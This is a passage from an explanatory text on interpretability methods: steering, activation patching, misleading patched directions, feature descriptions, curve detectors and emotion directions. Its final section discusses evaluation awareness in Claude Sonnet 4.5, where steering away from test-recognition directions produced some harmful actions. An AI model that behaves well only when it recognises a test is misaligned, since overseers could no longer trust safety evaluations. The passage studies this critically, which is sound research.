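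If removing a component has no effect, even when its most likely substitutes are removed too, researchers can say that the network does not need it for the behaviour they tested, with everything else left in place. This does not prove that the component is irrelevant, because there may always be another backup that nobody removed. To claim that the network never uses the component, researchers would also have to show that changing its activation leaves the output unchanged.

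## Activating or transplanting a component: what shows sufficiency

Researchers use three experiments to show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour. They amplify the component (steering), copy its activation from another run (activation patching), or keep it while replacing the activations around it (isolation). A component can pass one test and fail another, so a claim of sufficiency means little unless we know which test supports it.

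### Steering, patching and isolation

In steering, researchers add to a component's activation or hold it at a chosen value, then see whether the behaviour appears. Radford and colleagues steered their review-writing network by holding its sentiment neuron at +1 or −1. Applying electric current to the monkeys' area MT was a biological version of the same test. Success shows that the network can produce the behaviour when the component is active at that strength, but not that ordinary inputs ever activate the component so strongly.

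Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store a component's activation from this run and copy it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the difference in that component was enough to change the answer. The component does take the copied value on a real input, but that value may never occur together with the activations around it.

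To isolate a component, researchers keep its activation and replace the others with averages or with values from other inputs. A single component rarely preserves the behaviour on its own, because it usually needs later components to carry its signal to the output. Researchers therefore tend to isolate a set of components. If the behaviour survives, the set is enough to support it. But some members of the set may be unnecessary, since the entire network would also pass this test. The components whose activations were replaced may also contribute to the behaviour when the network is intact.

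A variation on our toy network shows how the three tests can give different results. Suppose units A and B are both 1 on a negative review and 0 on a neutral one, and the network outputs "complaint" if A + B is greater than 1.4. Half of the reviews are negative, so B's average is 0.5.

| Test of unit A | A + B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Patching: copy A from a negative review into a neutral one | 1 + 0 = 1 | No complaint |
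| Steering: set A to 2 on a neutral review | 2 + 0 = 2 | Complaint |
| Isolation: keep A on a negative review, set B to its average | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Complaint |
| Isolation: keep A on a negative review, take B from a neutral one | 1 + 0 = 1 | No complaint |

A passes two of these tests for sufficiency and fails the other two. Steering succeeds only because it sets A to a value that no review produces, and isolation succeeds only when the replacement for B supplies half of the missing signal.

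If a component passes any of the tests, Joshi and colleagues would accept that intervening on it changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that it is *the* mechanism for the behaviour or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of input.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole neuron or layer. If h_A and h_B are a layer's activations on inputs A and B, and v is a direction of length 1, copying A's value along v into the run on B gives

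h′ = h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output in the expected way even if the network does not normally use v. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of three activations. The output is h₂ + h₃, which is 1 on input A, where h_A = (2, 0, 1), and 0 on input B, where h_B = (0, 0, 0).

The first activation differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is 0 on both inputs, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the difference between A and B to the output. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected activation with the dormant one:

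1. The difference h_A − h_B is (2, 0, 1), and its size along v is 2/√2 = √2.
2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1, 0).
3. The new activations are (1, 1, 0), and the output is 1 + 0 = 1.

This is exactly the output that input A produces, yet the third activation is still 0. The patch has transferred part of the signal in the disconnected activation to the dormant one. Patching other parts of the layer reveals this.

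| Copied from A into B | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third activation only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First activation only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Adding a necessity test would not expose the problem. If we run the network on A but set the direction to its value on B, the activations become (1, −1, 1) and the output falls to 0. The direction also distinguishes the two inputs, since its value is √2 on A and 0 on B. It therefore passes simple tests of selectivity, necessity and sufficiency, although the input normally affects the output through the third activation.

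### The same effect in a language model

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each test prompt named two people, such as Mary and John, then named John again and ended just before the name of the person he gave something to. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that certain attention heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name appeared, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

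An MLP layer sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. The layer expands the model's activations to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded space have no effect on anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested both on sentences with names, objects and places that had not appeared in training. They swapped the order of the two names in each sentence, patched between the two versions, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100%, the preference is gone on average,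 and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name.

| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

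Copying one direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half of the model's preference, while copying the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. In contrast, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when a similar part was removed. It was also close to the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

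Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between receive that signal too, so some direction in their activations will usually reflect it. Another direction can write the signal back into the stream, whether or not the layer normally does so. Combining the two gives a direction that passes the patching test. Makelov and colleagues found one with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

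### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real features of how a network can spread information over many activations, and they argue that Makelov and colleagues' check would also rule out good explanations.

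Wu and colleagues show this with the toy example from the original paper, a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third activation carries the signal, so patching it should count as a genuine success. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5, the output rises from 1 to 5. But part of the patched direction, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises only to 1.8. This increase is 20% of the original one, so the patch fails the check even though it acts on the activation that carries the signal.

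The figure of 20% depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch produces the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the natural direction look worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.)

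Rescaling doesn't fix the check, because the misleading direction then also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the natural one does. Only one direction matters to this network's output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a vector that points along that one. The check therefore cannot distinguish the natural direction from the misleading one in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that the check does not provide a general definition of an illusion, though their calculation is not the best argument for this.

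Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty: how we interpret a patch depends on the directions we use to describe the activations. In the three-activation example, we called the first activation disconnected and the second dormant. But we could also describe them using the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. On input A, the first direction contributes +1 to the output and the second contributes −1, so they cancel. On this description, the patch copied one of two opposing signals and left the other behind, rather than creating a new route. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so we need some other reason to prefer one.

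Makelov and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the direction found in GPT-2's MLP layer represents the concept. Strong signals that cancel almost perfectly seem unlikely to be common. Attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different kinds of work, so it makes sense to treat them as separate units. A similar direction also exists when the layer's weights are random, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. The last reason seems strongest because it doesn't depend on which description we find more natural.

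Wu and colleagues also note that the patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that a model's preference can fall by half without changing its answers, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. When they repeated the experiment, patching in the MLP layer changed about 4% of answers and patching in the residual stream changed about 70%, close to the original results. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the preference is still important. Both points are reasonable, and a study that reports both the share of answers changed and the drop in preference lets readers see whether the patch changes answers or only shifts probabilities.

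In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to replace one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, with another. These patches often changed the answer completely, and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the other input's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact.

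This is a good objection to the experiment, but it makes the warning more important. A direction trained to produce an effect will often produce it, so the effect alone is poor evidence that the network normally uses the direction. The two groups agree on much of the remedy. Both want tests on new examples, and both found that the signal about name position was much easier to locate in the residual stream, where nothing earlier in the network can bypass the patch.

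### Editing a fact where the network does not keep it

Research on editing facts in language models had already run into a similar problem. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where a model seemed to store a fact, then slightly changed the weights of an MLP layer so that the model gave a new answer. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that these edits also worked in layers that supposedly did not store the fact, so a successful edit does not confirm that the right place has been found.

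Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that such an edit is very similar to an intervention along one direction in the layer's activations. They measured its success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced every score to below 0.001. The edits can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, and many layers could provide one whether or not they help recall the fact.

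Edits are meant to change the model, and a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact before. We should be similarly careful with steering. If adding a direction makes a model write hostile reviews, we know the direction can produce hostility, but we still need to find out whether the model uses it when it writes a hostile review without steering.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

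Researchers usually label a component by the inputs that activate it, then try to use it to produce the labeled concept. This can fail because the label may not predict what amplifying the component does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both observations.

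They compared the usual method of describing a feature from its strongest inputs with two methods based on outputs. One output method reads off the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's final layer. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. A language model turns each list into a description, and every description then faces two tests:

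1. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average.
2. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature and, separately, two random features. A language model reads the three sets of resulting text and tries to pick the one that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

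Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both. Even so, the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual stream features, and 45% to 50% of the time for features and neurons in MLP layers. We still can't say what activating many components will do.

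Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a broader version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Disagreement is probably more common among features in general, because this sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

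A feature's effects on a model's output can sometimes help researchers find activating inputs they had missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which no text in a large collection had activated, and wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successes came from a prompt with only one token after the start-of-text marker, so it isn't clear how often the features would be active in ordinary writing.

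#### Scores for detecting and producing

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list. To calculate the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions:

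output score = change in [(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability]

One feature in the study responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate amplification did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of amplification, the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

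Few features in the two Gemma models tested scored high for both roles. Features in early layers typically had high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, while those in the middle tended to score low on both. This makes sense if early layers process the input and late layers prepare the next output. But a low score may also reflect the method. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might have an important effect that no list of 20 tokens would capture.

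The output score helps to predict which features will steer well. The average number of a feature's listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features made no significant difference. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

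On AxBench, a separate benchmark that provides a more independent test, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) in another. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with lower scores from an earlier study rather than with their own unfiltered features. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt still worked much better, with scores of about 1.07 in both cases.

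#### Two features for green

A feature's inputs and the tokens it promotes may not be enough to predict whether changing the feature will change the model's answer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and both promote tokens related to green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and inhibiting the other had no effect.

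The two features influence different later features, which made the difference between them clear. The feature that had mattered was linked to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". The other was linked to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Each feature therefore mattered for one question about green and perhaps not for the other.

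Goel and colleagues then tested whether these connections help to predict which feature matters. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. A language model, Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. The score was

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

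A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the inputs that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. Using all three gave 0.355. Goel and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and the exact figures could easily change because they come from only ten groups.

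Most of the tests inhibit a feature, so they are evidence about necessity more than sufficiency. Other tests amplified several features related to desperation, and only the one with connections to acting on desperation, rather than discussing it, changed the model's behaviour. This suggests that a feature's connections help predict the effects of both inhibiting and amplifying it, but it is only one example.

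### The same intervention under four prompts

The effect of steering also depends on the rest of the input. Li and colleagues (2026), whose results Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, identified a group of connected SAE features that help Gemma-2-2B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They amplified this sentiment circuit under four prompts and measured the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

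| Prompt | F1 before | F1 after | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 | 68% |
| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 | 48% |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 | 32% |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 | 22% |

The same circuit in the same model seems very powerful under the first prompt and almost unimportant under the fourth. This is probably partly because the model had less room to improve under the better prompts, but the gains also shrink as a share of the room available. The reviews that the model still misjudges under a good prompt may be harder. Amplification may also mainly make up for a bad prompt, since the scores differ by 41 points before amplification and by only 7 afterward. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't separate such explanations.

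Two details of the method limit what the gains show about sufficiency. Li and colleagues used labelled examples to choose how strongly to amplify the circuit, so they had tuned the intervention for this kind of task. They also took the model's answer from its scores for the possible labels as the first output token, so the results don't show what the model would have written if it had generated text freely.

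Similarly, in the MT experiments, the effect of the same current could depend on the depth of the dots. In both cases, an average over conditions would have hidden the variation. If Li and colleagues had tested only the first prompt, they could have made the true but misleading claim that amplifying the circuit improves sentiment classification by 37 points.

### When steering fails

A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that a component cannot produce a behaviour. The researchers may have chosen the wrong strength or prompt, or changed only part of what matters, since an SAE can split one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to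 steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including them too.

How researchers construct a direction can matter as much as the concept. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a particular language. A direction calculated from average differences in the model's activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while one calculated from average differences in SAE features scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the SAE. But a researcher who tried only the second could have badly underestimated how easily this model can switch languages.

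### Controls for a sufficiency test

If amplifying a feature for hostility makes reviews more hostile, amplifying something else might have done so too. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions or features. A random direction of the same length as the feature's may still barely affect the output, because later layers may be insensitive to it. For a stricter control, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test adjusts the strength of each random feature until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the feature under test does. Any remaining difference then reflects how the probabilities change, not how much.

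The strength of the intervention should also be compatible with the claim. Arad and colleagues steer with

new activation = old activation + s × largest activation of any feature on the prompt

and use s = 10 for their output score. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature can do, but a feature at ten times the strength of the strongest one on the prompt is probably in a state that ordinary text never produces. For a claim about the feature's normal role, researchers should test values that it takes on real inputs and report how the effect grows with strength. They should check the activations that the intervention changes along the way, too. In the three-activation example, the patched direction takes a value that occurs naturally on input A, but it gives the second activation a value of 1, which neither input produces.

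Their steering method also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which the edit described in the previous section adds back. Running the model with the reconstruction but no amplification would show how much of the change in the output comes from the omission.

Patching a single direction requires further comparisons. Researchers can also patch the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did, and investigate further if a small part has a much larger effect than the whole. They can repeat the search for a direction in a layer with random weights, and test the direction on facts or sentences not used in training. These checks make the most common errors much less likely, but a direction that passes them could still be misleading.

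Finally, an intervention can produce the target behaviour while changing much else. When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature for hair too much, the model wrote "hair" over and over. This would score very well on a count of words about hair, so they also checked fluency by measuring how predictable the text was to another language model. An intervention may also change the topic. Joshi and colleagues warn that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may find a direction that mixes the two. For example, if most of the hostile reviews in a dataset are about broken electronics, a direction taken from them might turn a review of a novel into a complaint about a faulty charger. A sentiment classifier would count that as a success, and only a measure of topic would reveal the mistake.

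## Claims supported by several kinds of evidence

Any single test can mislead, so researchers sometimes run several on the same component. Claims about curves, emotions and the recognition of tests each have more than one kind of evidence, but the evidence supports some labels much better than others.

### Curve detectors in an image network

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. Many researchers doubted at the time that neurons tracked properties people could name. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels.

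They split "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

- Causality: the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that usually accompanies curves.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: they do not also respond to something unrelated.
- Family: together, they cover every orientation.

All four are claims about selectivity. "Causality" here means only that curves make the neurons fire, whether or not the firing affects what the network does.

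For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The groups were curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, curves more than 45 degrees away from it, imperfect curves, and images without a curve. The strongest activations occurred on curves at the preferred orientation, and the strongest inhibition occurred on curves facing other ways.

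Cammarata drew equal numbers of images from each band of activation, which has the same drawback as a balanced test set. The neuron fires on about 11% of ordinary photographs, usually weakly. By Cammarata's labels, it fires weakly or not at all on most curves. The researchers give no precision-recall curve because they think labelling errors would dominate recall. Suppose the neuron fires on all 1,000 real curves in a collection and does not fire on a million images without one. If a person mislabels 1% of those million images as curves, the neuron appears to miss 10,000 curves, and its measured recall is about 9%.

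Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its strength:

contribution = activation × how often that activation occurs

If a neuron fires at strength 100 on 5 images of curves and at strength 5 on 100 other images, curves account for under 5% of its firings but half of its total activation. For the neuron that Cammarata and colleagues studied, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, but 45% of the activation still came from images that were not labelled as curves or imperfect curves.

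They examined some of these images by tracing what had activated the neuron. Its input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each earlier neuron contributes its activation times its weight. Visualising these contributions revealed faint curves in many of the disputed images. Clocks are common among the images that activate the neuron most, and there too the contributions came from the curves in the picture rather than from clocks as such. But if researchers use the neuron's own inputs to overrule the human label, they will hardly ever find the neuron wrong. It would be fairer to have a second person label the disputed images.

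Drawn images avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know what each one contains. They varied orientation and curvature separately, and the best drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The researchers used angles as hard negatives, since an angle can point the same way as a curve but has a corner instead of an arc. The neuron responded less to angles than to curves, and its strongest response grew at each step as the researchers rounded the corner. They also generated images from scratch, adjusting the pixels to make the neurons fire as strongly as possible. This always produced curves, even when they rewarded variety.

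The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less reliable than their average responses suggest.

To test the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron. Its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. There were two large gaps in the range of orientations, though neurons that respond to two separate orientations help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps. These detectors are directions that combine neurons. The family claim therefore seems true of the layer but not quite true of the ten neurons.

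The same methods can also lead researchers to reject a label. One neuron in the next layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, except that it also responded to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the neurons

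*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from the connections between neurons. The curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. The large positive weights in this grid form a curve when both neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when they respond most strongly to opposite orientations. The pattern also rotates with the orientation that the later neuron responds to most strongly.

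The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The grids also simplify the network slightly, because they merge two steps and ignore an operation between them that sets negative values to zero. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, as we would expect if they carry information about curves.

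In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the rules they thought they had found in the original network. On drawn curves of various sizes and orientations, these hand-made neurons responded approximately as the original ones did.

Ablation and steering cannot provide the evidence that these two tests do. When researchers steer a neuron, they set its activation themselves, so the result would be the same whatever normally makes the neuron fire. Ablation results do depend on what makes it fire, but only for the inputs tested. The incoming weights determine the neuron's response to every input, including untested ones. If the researchers had seen a large positive weight from a fur detector, for instance, they would have had reason to suspect a second trigger before finding any picture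 that set it off.

Rebuilding the neurons tests whether the explanation is complete enough to produce a working copy. A convincing description, such as "it looks for pieces of curve arranged along a longer curve", can leave out an essential step, but a network built from it would then fail. Reading the original weights is also necessary, because there are many ways to detect a curve and a working copy might use a different one. The published comparison used only drawn curves, so the copy could match the original on those and still differ on photographs of fur or lettering, where a rare second trigger would appear.

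Olah and colleagues' seven arguments for curve detectors provide about as good evidence of selectivity as one can get. But none of them involves removing or activating the neurons and measuring how the network classifies photographs, so they don't show how much the network's answers depend on these neurons. For MT, researchers also had evidence from lesions and stimulation.

This work is now mainly of historical interest, and its approach has only partly carried over to language models. One reason, which Olah and colleagues anticipated, is that polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, are common and make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* calls such neurons a significant barrier to the original project.

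Language model researchers now more often examine connections between SAE features, as Goel and colleagues did with their two features for green. Even then, attention moves information between words differently for each input, so the weights alone don't determine what will influence a feature. Rebuilding would be harder still, since people can write down rules for drawing a curve but not for recognising hostility. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes giving up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering in favour of methods that succeed on measurable tasks.

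### Emotion directions in language models

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, has directions for emotion concepts and that steering along them changes its behaviour. This could be true whether or not the model feels anything. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so independent researchers have tested this kind of claim on other models. Their results are only indirect evidence about Claude, but they show which explanations a study of emotion directions has to rule out.

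*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters towards calm, hostility, happiness and desperation, and away from calm. The activation of the target emotion moved in the expected direction in all 45 combinations of model and steering direction. But at similar steering strengths, the change ranged from 16 for happiness in a Llama model to 7,591 for happiness in a Gemma model.

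The Gemma model's raw emotion scores are hundreds of times larger, but the paper attributes much of the difference to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to cluster around a few directions instead of spreading out evenly. We therefore can't use the raw scores to compare models. Adding a direction to a model's activations also raises its activation along that direction by simple arithmetic, so an internal score of this kind is weaker evidence than a change in what the model writes.

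*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a line between joy and anger taken from a probe. Three raters who did not know which text was which all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Joyful text stayed fluent, but angry text became garbled profanity. Steering towards anger by way of a neutral state produced better-formed words, though the raters still found the text incoherent.

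The paper concludes that these directions are "actively involved" in how the model generates emotion, but steering alone can't show that. The collapse also makes the anger result hard to interpret. Raters can recognise anger from swear words alone, so a direction that only promotes swearing would have passed the raters' test. The joy result is more convincing because the model kept writing normally.

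*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It derived emotion directions from pictures, added them to or subtracted them from the activations of three models that process both images and text, and measured how each model's predictions about emotion changed. Adding and subtracting a direction had opposite effects that were selective for that emotion. Neither random directions of the same length nor directions at right angles to the emotion directions reproduced this pattern.

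The random directions used as controls also shifted the predictions, by 0.16 to 0.29 and always upwards in one of the three models, and by at most 0.11 in the other two. Without these controls, a researcher who only added emotion directions, and never subtracted them, might have attributed to emotion part of an effect that any disturbance produces. Using pictures also helps, because a direction derived from them is less likely to represent only emotion words. But the test measured the models' judgements about emotion, which may depend on different components from those that affect the tone of their writing.

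Evidence of necessity is weaker. Removing emotion directions made two small models worse at judging tweets, but those directions overlapped with directions for sentiment, so "unpleasantness" might explain some results as well as "anger" or "desperation" does. A direction for desperation might also track the situation, such as a deadline or a threat, instead of the emotion. Researchers could check this by testing the direction on descriptions of a calm person facing a deadline and a desperate person facing none, with no emotion words in either description.

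### Representations linked to recognising a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic placed it in invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes one set of 100 scenarios in which the model never took the harmful action, but remarked in over 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

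The researchers first trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on such scenarios during the later stages of training. Several of the ten features that had increased most were related to fake or fictional content. On the set of 100, the researchers recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, so these features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. The features changed very little on ordinary documents.

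They then selected 14 directions: the four most interesting of these features, six other SAE features, and four differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as a prompt about a test and a prompt about a conversation. They steered the model away from each direction and measured the model's behaviour.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, normally | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, after steering |
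|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 100 temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced these mentions by less and led to no harmful actions, so the size of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the second set, one extra harmful action in 50 attempts is a rate of 2%, and a model with a true rate of 2% would still show none in 50 attempts about 36% of the time, so those small increases are weak evidence by themselves.

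The control also fits some of the directions better than others. Anthropic matched the random features to the strength of the SAE features, but the four directions from contrasting prompts varied in strength. Anthropic also chose the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible while keeping the output coherent. It acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat, even in responses that read well.

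Comparisons with random features help rule out general damage, but they can't show that "recognises a test" is the right label. None of the four features from the first step has that label. Anthropic calls them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Each label is narrower than "this is a test" in some ways and broader in others. For example, fictional content includes novels, which aren't tests.

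The first feature may detect misconduct rather than tests. It promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the scenarios are full of misconduct. Perhaps it helps the model recognise misconduct, and without it the model goes along with what it is asked to do. If the feature tracks tests, the extra harmful actions suggest that Anthropic's safety scores were too favourable. But if it tracks misconduct, it would also be active when the model encountered misconduct in a real company, and the scores could be accurate.

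Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that its directions mix recognition of tests with representations of good or bad behaviour. It thinks this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the examples that activate the features are about ethics. This is a reasonable reply for the contrasting prompts, but it is less reassuring for a feature that promotes "fraud". Researchers could check whether such a feature responds to fraud or to tests by recording its activation on genuine reports of fraud and on obviously artificial tests in which nobody does anything wrong.

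In the experiment, the researchers observed that the model mentioned tests less often and sometimes behaved worse. This shows that a very simple direction can change a model's behaviour in a useful experiment. Nanda admires how simple the method was and describes it as apparently getting the model to stop thinking that it was in an evaluation, but several labels for the direction are compatible with the observations.

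### Why independent tests count for more

Imagine that a label is wrong and that researchers give it several chances to fail. Let q be the probability that a wrong label passes any one test by luck. Let s be the probability that the tests share a flaw that lets it pass all of them. If the tests are otherwise independent, then

P(a wrong label passes n tests) = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

With q = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a wrong label passes one test 28% of the time and three tests about 11% of the time. A fourth test of the same kind lowers this only to 10.1%, and further repeats can never bring it below 10%. But if the fourth test does not share the flaw, the figure falls to about 2%. The real values of q and s are unknown, so nobody can use this formula to calculate how far to trust a particular label. It still shows why a different test is usually more useful than another repeat once the first few have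 succeeded.

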